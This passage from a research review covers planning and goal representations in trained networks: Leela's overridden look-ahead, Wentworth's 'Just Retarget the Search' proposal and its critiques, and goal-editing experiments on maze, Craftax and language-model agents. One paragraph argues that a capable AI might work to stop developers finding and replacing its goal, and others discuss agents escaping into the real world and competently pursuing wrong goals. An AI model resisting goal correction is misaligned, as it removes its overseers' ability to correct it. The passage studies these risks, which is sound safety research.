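Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on Leela's look-ahead to see whether the look-ahead fails in these positions. The main results held up. In one puzzle, cutting the single connection that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting this connection had a larger effect than cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same attention head at once.

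A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy in the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in the solved ones. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so the lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that look-ahead is weaker in them.

There is good evidence that look-ahead works in these positions, but it may not be the only reason the correct move appears. Cutting the connection removed the correct move from first place in only 29.9% of the puzzles where look-ahead was clearly active and the move ranked first just before the last layer. Other connections may carry the same information, or simpler patterns may also favour the move.

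The override happens mostly in the final step, which processes each square separately. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step and drops from first place only in this final step.

### A learned preference for safe play

The network's replacement moves suggested that it had learned to play cautiously. "Safe" here is a chess term for moves that protect one's king and avoid threats. To measure this preference, Sandmann and colleagues used parts of Stockfish's old hand-written scoring formula. For a concept c, such as king safety, a layer's preference is

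the sum over all legal moves m of p(m) × (c after m − c before m)

where p(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m. Suppose a quiet move raises the king-safety score by 20 and a sacrifice lowers it by 30. A layer that gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% has a preference of 14 − 9 = 5. If a later layer changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the preference rises to 18 − 3 = 15. Across many positions, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

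To test whether this preference causes the override, the researchers added to the network's activations a vector that reduced its emphasis on the opponent's threats. They chose the vector's strength using 10,000 general puzzles. Adding it just before the last layer raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same vector recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the larger collection, which they had not used to choose it. Random vectors helped far less.

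This is good causal evidence that cautious play contributes to the override, though the vector does more than undo it. With the vector, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, which had no forgotten solution to recover. The vector seems to make the network more willing to attack, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the vector simply favours captures, checks and sacrifices, but this explained only part of the effect. They haven't identified the weights that produce the cautious preference, and Stockfish's concepts may not match the network's.

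The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes either. As described in the section on heuristics, the search used in training puts 93.1% of its weight on the correct move in these puzzles. If such positions had come up, training would have taught the network to play the solution. They most likely never came up, so a preference that works well in ordinary games carried over to positions where it is wrong.

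### Why the last layer is still useful

Removing the last layer would make Leela much weaker. In a tournament between versions of the network that stop at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without the last layer was rated 1670. In puzzles that the full network solves, the last layer raises the median probability of the correct move from 46.9% to 79.5%.

The table shows how often the whole chess program plays the correct first move when its tree search uses the policy from either layer. When the search examines only one position, the program plays the policy's first choice.

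| Puzzles | Policy taken from | 1 position | 8 positions | 128 positions | 2,048 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Last layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Second-last layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 94.8% | 99.3% |
| Solved | Last layer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Solved | Second-last layer | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

With enough search, the program nearly always overrides the network's bias toward cautious moves. Engineers gave the tree search the final decision, so this result doesn't support Ruthenis's claim that a learned planner would take control by itself. The forgotten puzzles don't refute the claim either, because they come from a finished network and the claim is about how control shifts during training. Chess also has fixed rules, so a planner has less opportunity to lead the system into a new kind of environment.

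The results fit Alexander's account better. Leela has had a lot of training, but in rare positions a habit that is usually right still overrides a correct calculation. This resembles weak willpower only loosely, because nothing suggests that Leela's look-ahead and its caution have different goals. We also don't know whether the look-ahead is a full planner that compares alternatives.

Shard theory can describe the caution as a learned influence that competes with others to determine the move. However, the steering vector that the researchers calculated from ordinary games also worked in unusual puzzles, which suggests a broad preference rather than one active only in particular contexts. They didn't test whether the preference uses the network's look-ahead, as shard theory would predict for a drive that uses planning as a tool.

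Forgotten puzzles also occur in other Leela networks, but the causal experiments cover only one network. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar cases in language models, where a correct answer can be read from the middle layers but is overridden in later layers by false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user.

Sandmann and colleagues suspect that such overrides could be harder to correct in reasoning models than in Leela. Leela's tree search can find moves that are better than the policy rated them, whereas reinforcement learning on written reasoning usually learns only from the model's own complete attempts. If a model's habits make it try the right approach in only 0.1% of attempts, a batch of 16 will miss it about 98% of the time, leaving training with no success to reinforce. They haven't tested this, and they leave open whether similar overrides affect mathematical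 reasoning.

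## Where the planner's goal is held and whether it can be changed

When the planner chooses the system's actions, those actions depend on the planner's goal. Developers may want to change that goal because they specified it badly, because training produced a different goal from the one they specified, or because their own preferences have changed. Whether they can change it without retraining the system depends on how the system stores it.

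### Three arrangements

Suppose the platform agent always heads for the exit on the right, and an experimenter edits its network to send it to a vase on the left. The effect of the edit should depend on which of three arrangements the network has.

In an agent with a *central goal*, the search uses a single representation of the exit to score plans and choose subgoals. If the experimenter replaces that representation with one of the vase, the agent immediately plans a good route to the vase. If a pit blocks that route, the agent looks for another.

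With *distributed goals*, no single part of the network represents the exit as the goal. One heuristic proposes moving right, a second gives high scores to plans that end at a door, and a third lowers the scores of plans that pass near spikes. If an experimenter changes the second heuristic to favour vases, the search still receives proposals that mostly lead right, so the agent may go to a vase near its usual path but ignore one at the far left. Shard theory predicts this kind of arrangement.

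With *temporary subgoals*, the agent's surroundings trigger one target after another, such as a key and then a ladder, and the search plans for the current one. If the experimenter replaces the ladder with the vase, the agent reaches the vase competently and then continues with whatever target comes next. To change the agent's behaviour for longer, the experimenter would have to repeat the edit or change the process that sets the targets. Language models that search in writing are close to this case, since each prompt can supply a new target.

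In a short experiment, the experimenter could mistake a temporary subgoal for a central goal, because a search with a central goal also works through subgoals. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to watch what the agent does after it reaches the vase. If the agent has a central goal, it should resume planning for the exit from almost anywhere in the level. Otherwise, what it does next should depend much more on where the detour has left it.

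### Just Retarget the Search

If a system has a central goal, developers might be able to correct that goal directly. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the name "Just Retarget the Search". Developers would find the AI's internal concept for what they want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. They would then find its search process and make that concept the search's goal.

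This would solve inner alignment, the problem of making a system's own objective match the one its developers intended, but not outer alignment, the problem of choosing an objective that is safe to pursue. Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He recommends it as a baseline to compare more complicated schemes against.

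The proposal needs four premises:

1. Training produces a retargetable search.
2. Developers can locate the search's goal input.
3. The system's own concepts can express the intended goal.
4. The rest of the system doesn't work against the change.

Wentworth states only two of these as assumptions, that a retargetable search forms and that the system has a suitable concept. His method also depends on the other two.

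#### A retargetable search forms

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the systems we care about would contain such a search. Like Vendrov, he expected limits on computation to favour heuristics. A model might compare ten plans or a million, but the result would then depend mostly on the heuristics that generate the plans. He argued that even an A* search would be hard to retarget, because its heuristic is specific to the goal as well as the setting.

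Even if the edit changed the platform agent's scoring perfectly, the search could choose only from the plans its heuristics propose. If they propose 20 plans, each with an independent 1% chance of leading to the vase, the search will have a suitable plan to choose 18% of the time.

Wentworth replied that relaxation can generate heuristics for a new goal, and that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal (see the section on heuristics). He added that subgoals useful for almost any purpose, such as acquiring money, may be among the heuristics that depend on the environment.

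Another commenter thought this underestimated the value of specialised heuristics, most of which a chess program would lose if its goal changed. The commenter expected these heuristics to multiply a system's speed, so a retargeted AI might fall far behind AIs that kept their original goals. Someone replied that a retargeted AI would indeed be less efficient, but could still be good enough if competition is limited and developers retarget all the AIs that matter.

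Wentworth's answer was that very specialised systems won't be the generally intelligent ones that pose most of the risk. But a general system can rely heavily on specialised heuristics, as people do in their own professions. If such a system were retargeted, it might be able to pursue the new goal, but not very well. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on how much competition there is.

Wentworth also suggests that a system without a retargetable search may not be very dangerous. But the lack of such a search isn't enough to show this, because Demski's mesa-controllers could steer effectively towards a harmful outcome without searching.

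#### Developers can locate the goal input

Shah described two designs that Wentworth might have in mind. In one, the whole system is a search with a single goal. Shah saw no reason for that search to stay general, because training could fill it with heuristics for its only goal. In the other, the system sets itself subgoals and passes each to a search subroutine. The system's behaviour depends on the part that sets the subgoals, so retargeting the subroutine might not help.

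Wentworth had roughly the second design in mind. He replied that much of the subgoal-setting happens inside the search, which calls itself on smaller problems, and that developers should change only the "outermost call". In his example of the trip from Los Angeles to Seattle, replacing the waypoint Sacramento changes only the route, while replacing Seattle changes the destination and the search then chooses new waypoints.

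Shah found this design plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, although he expected search to play a smaller part in real systems. The reply depends on there being an outermost call with a lasting goal. If a system has only temporary subgoals, developers have no lasting goal to replace.

Shah also objected that the method needs very good interpretability tools. In debate, a scheme in which AIs criticise each other's answers, even knowing just that an opponent is thinking about dangerous pathogens may help. Such partial information isn't enough for retargeting, because developers have to know which representation the search uses as its goal.

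#### The system's concepts can express the goal

The natural abstraction hypothesis is, roughly, that different minds in the same world tend to form the same high-level concepts. If it is true, an AI might have a concept close to "what the user intends". But it might not have a concept of anything as complicated as human values.

Wentworth replies that developers probably won't find the target as a ready-made concept and will have to write it in the AI's internal language by combining existing concepts. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values", and leaves the question of which targets work to experiments.

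A commenter pointed out that having a concept doesn't mean being able to plan for it. The platform agent may recognise an unbroken vase without having learned which of its actions break vases. If developers then make unbroken vases its goal, it will predict badly which plans achieve it. More experience could fix this, so the objection is weaker if developers train the agent further after changing its goal.

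#### The rest of the system doesn't work against the change

Shah expected that we could not easily retarget an adult human's search, even if we could read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought we basically could, although the result would be very unlike a normal human because it would pursue its target single-mindedly. He pointed out that people already take on nearly arbitrary tasks at work.

That example supports his view of subgoals better than his view of final goals. An employee who has to ship books by Christmas can plan the task well, but usually does it for the salary or because they care about the organisation. If the task conflicts with these reasons, the employee may refuse it. Changing the task therefore doesn't change the employee's final goal.

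A capable AI might also oppose the change deliberately. If its goal is to reach the exit, a plan that keeps developers from finding and replacing that goal may score well, because the agent is then more likely to reach exits in future. Wentworth proposes retargeting the search regularly during training, even when it is only partly formed, so that a misaligned system never develops to the point of resisting. But a partly formed search may be much harder to recognise than a finished one.

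One commenter suggested using the same tools to screen models instead of editing them. If developers can read the goal of a search, they can discard a model that has the wrong one and train another with modified settings. This avoids a conflict between a new goal and old heuristics, but it takes more computation. And if developers go through many models until one appears to have the right goal, they may end up with a model whose goal they have misread.

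### Redirecting a maze network

The best-known attempt to change a goal inside a trained network used a much simpler system. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that moves through mazes to find a piece of cheese. The network, which another group had trained, has 3.5 million parameters. It has no memory, so it chooses each move from a single image of the maze.

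In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right of the maze, but in the experiments it could be anywhere. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the 5,239 mazes studied in which the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate. In many of the others it headed for the corner instead, and in some it went to neither.

Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to reach it if the cheese was close to the corner, few steps from the point where the paths separate, or close to that point in a straight line. A good planner would take the number of steps into account, but the straight-line distance shouldn't matter if walls make the path longer. The effect of straight-line distance suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit.

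About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. The researchers watched these grids while moving the cheese and found 11 channels with high values near its position. To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the activations in them with activations from other mazes. They did this in 200 mazes and checked the most likely move at the point where the paths separate. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

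The researchers then set a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value, at a chosen location in one of these channels (channel 55). The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

### How often the redirection failed

The edit worked less well in larger mazes and for targets further from the agent's usual path from the bottom left to the top right. One of the researchers guessed, without measuring it, that an edit of about 11 activations would succeed around half the time for targets at the top left of the largest mazes and about 14% of the time for targets at the bottom right.

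The researchers removed the cheese and calculated how likely the agent was to walk straight to each square when they targeted it. To make long and short routes comparable, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps along each route. In 13 × 13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for an edit to all 11 channels. These are per-step probabilities, not success rates. At 0.695 per step, the agent would complete a ten-step route without deviating about 2.6% of the time, but it can also reach the square after a wrong turn.

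Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers hadn't found. The evidence fits Mini and colleagues' description of the network's goals as redundant and distributed, because a complete edit to a central goal should have worked as well as moving the cheese and should have removed the pull of the corner.

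A further experiment suggests that the channels may not hold a goal at all. The researchers calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, and subtracted it while the agent moved. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese. In most of the mazes they show, it behaved as if the cheese weren't there, so the subtraction may have changed where the network registers cheese rather than how strongly it pursues it. Likewise, the edit to channel 55 may work by making the network act as though there were cheese at the target.

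It hardly matters for redirecting this agent whether an intervention changes its goal or its belief about where the cheese is. The difference would matter in a more capable system, because a false belief is a poor substitute for a new goal. A planner that wrongly expects cheese at a certain square would correct its belief on arriving there and keep looking for cheese.

### Later attempts

Bush and colleagues edited a Sokoban agent's plans, which changed its route but not its goal. Other researchers have tried to find and change the goal itself in agents that can pursue several goals.

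*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) describes a small agent that picks up coloured keys on a 4 × 4 grid. Training alternated between phases of 15 rounds, rewarding the agent mainly for the blue key in one phase and mainly for the purple key in the next. At first the agent took longer than one phase to learn the task, but later it switched keys within a single phase. This suggests that it kept some structure useful for both goals and changed only a small part of its network. The project had not yet located that part, and a fast switch during training could also come from many small changes throughout the network.

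*Searching for Goals* (2025) reports a mostly negative result from a larger experiment, in which an agent played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft where players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The game rewards long chains of subgoals, so the researchers hoped it would encourage a planner that could serve many goals. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps without a built-in model of the game.

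Probes could predict the agent's likely next goals from its activations, but probes on the raw input did about as well, because the situation usually makes the best next goal obvious. This information fails the "learned" condition in Li and colleagues' criteria, described in the section on world-models. When the researchers used the probes' vectors to steer the agent towards another goal, its behaviour didn't change as intended.

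They had more success with the weights. They trained copies of the agent further, each on a single goal such as killing cows or building bridges across water, and then transferred only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original agent perform as well as the fully retrained copy. But each goal needed its own retraining, and the agent didn't seem to have one set of weights that could serve any goal. The researchers concluded that it has reflexes for specific goals. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, the forum version, reports that they were "unsuccessful in locating and retargeting a goal-directed reasoning capability". The agent may still represent its goals in a form that their simple probes couldn't detect.

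Agents that receive a goal as input are easier to study, because experimenters know where the goal enters. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) finds that such an agent is drawn to places whose internal representation resembles that of its goal. When the researchers changed the representation of one patch of the environment to match the goal, the agent often detoured into the patch, even on the way to the real goal. The goal input was correct throughout. The detours came from how the agent compared places with its goal, so setting the right goal in a search wouldn't prevent errors of this kind.

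Two projects have designed similar tests for language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B moves around a grid. The researchers insert activations from a run with the goal in a different place and check whether the next move changes. They use only cases where no move is best for both goals and where the model chose well in both runs, so a lack of skill can't explain the result.

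*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studies the steps of longer tasks. The researchers alter 250 attention heads that seem to carry information about the current subgoal, then let the model continue writing. A second model judges whether the text carries out the inserted subgoal, the original one, a mixture or neither. Only text that carries out the inserted subgoal counts as a success. A high success rate would show that the next step is retargetable. Showing that the final goal is retargetable too would require the altered model to choose its later steps to fit the new goal without further edits.

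### When the world-model's concepts change

Even a successful edit might not last, because a goal refers to concepts in the world-model and those concepts can change. Ruthenis imagines an agent trained to collect a pixelated golden coin in platform games, and asks what it would pursue if it escaped into the real world, where nothing closely resembles that coin.

In the game, the coin might be the only golden object, the only round one, the only one at the far end of the level, and the only one that ends the level when touched. One or more of these four features can be combined into 15 different definitions, all of which pick out the coin in every training level. Outside the game, they pick out different things or nothing. A planner could end up looking for jewellery, wheels or pictures of coins, and its training gives no reason to prefer any of these.

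The same problem can arise without a change of environment. Suppose the agent's world-model first treats the coin as a solid object, and later represents the game as a program in which the coin is an entry in memory. If the planner still uses its old coin detector, it might continue as before. If it translates the goal into the new concepts, the goal might become a certain value in memory, and setting the entry to that value directly would then count as success. If the new model has nothing that corresponds to the coin, the planner might score all plans equally and have no goal to pursue.

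Ruthenis expects the agent to translate its goal into the concepts of its new environment. He suggests it would then store a simplified version because the full definition takes too much memory. If the simplification is imperfect, the agent may pursue somewhat different goals in different environments, and its actions may conflict. This is speculation, like the rest of his account, but any system whose goal is defined through learned concepts will need some way to deal with new ones.

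For "Just Retarget the Search", this means finding the right concept once may not be enough. Wentworth notes that the AI should be competent enough to handle such shifts, since otherwise the target may break down. But competence alone doesn't guarantee the right translation. A very capable agent could understand all 15 definitions of the coin and still have no information about which one its developers meant.

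### Competent pursuit of a wrong goal

The usual safety argument about planners starts from how they behave in new situations. The agent in the earlier example learned to look for red things instead of doors. If a locked gate stands in front of something red, its planner can look for a key or a way round. It overcomes obstacles to the wrong target as effectively as it would overcome obstacles to the right one. An agent made of rules that fail in the new situation is more likely to keep walking into the gate, which is also a fault but is easy to notice and achieves little.

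In the more dangerous kind of failure, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation, the system's skills carry over to new situations, but it uses them for an unintended goal. The maze network is an example, and also a counter-example to a simple contrast between planners and heuristics. In many new mazes, it finds its way past the cheese and towards the top-right corner. But nobody has shown that it compares routes or predicts the results of its moves, and the effect of straight-line distance suggests at least part of its behaviour comes from simple cues.

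The network might contain a search that the researchers didn't look for, since 15 layers allow some computation about routes. If it doesn't, heuristics alone are enough to pursue a wrong goal competently. In either case, training explains the failure well. The network learned to find its way through new mazes because their layouts varied widely, but the cheese's position varied so little that going towards the corner almost always brought the agent closer to it.

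Planners can also fail through incompetence, for instance when their world-model is wrong. So whether or not a system plans, it is likely to pursue a wrong goal competently when its skills generalise further than its goal does. Planning makes this more likely because a planner can combine what it knows to deal with new kinds of obstacle. The maze network's skills probably extend only to similar mazes, and it would have no way to work out what a key is for.

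Developers can therefore reduce the risk by varying the target in training as widely as the obstacles. The maze experiments give some support for this. Of 15 networks, each trained with cheese in a top-right region of a different size, the two with the smallest regions, 1 × 1 and 2 × 2, never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 area. The others sometimes did. But even the 5 × 5 network often passed the cheese by, so a little variety weakened the wrong goal but did not remove it.
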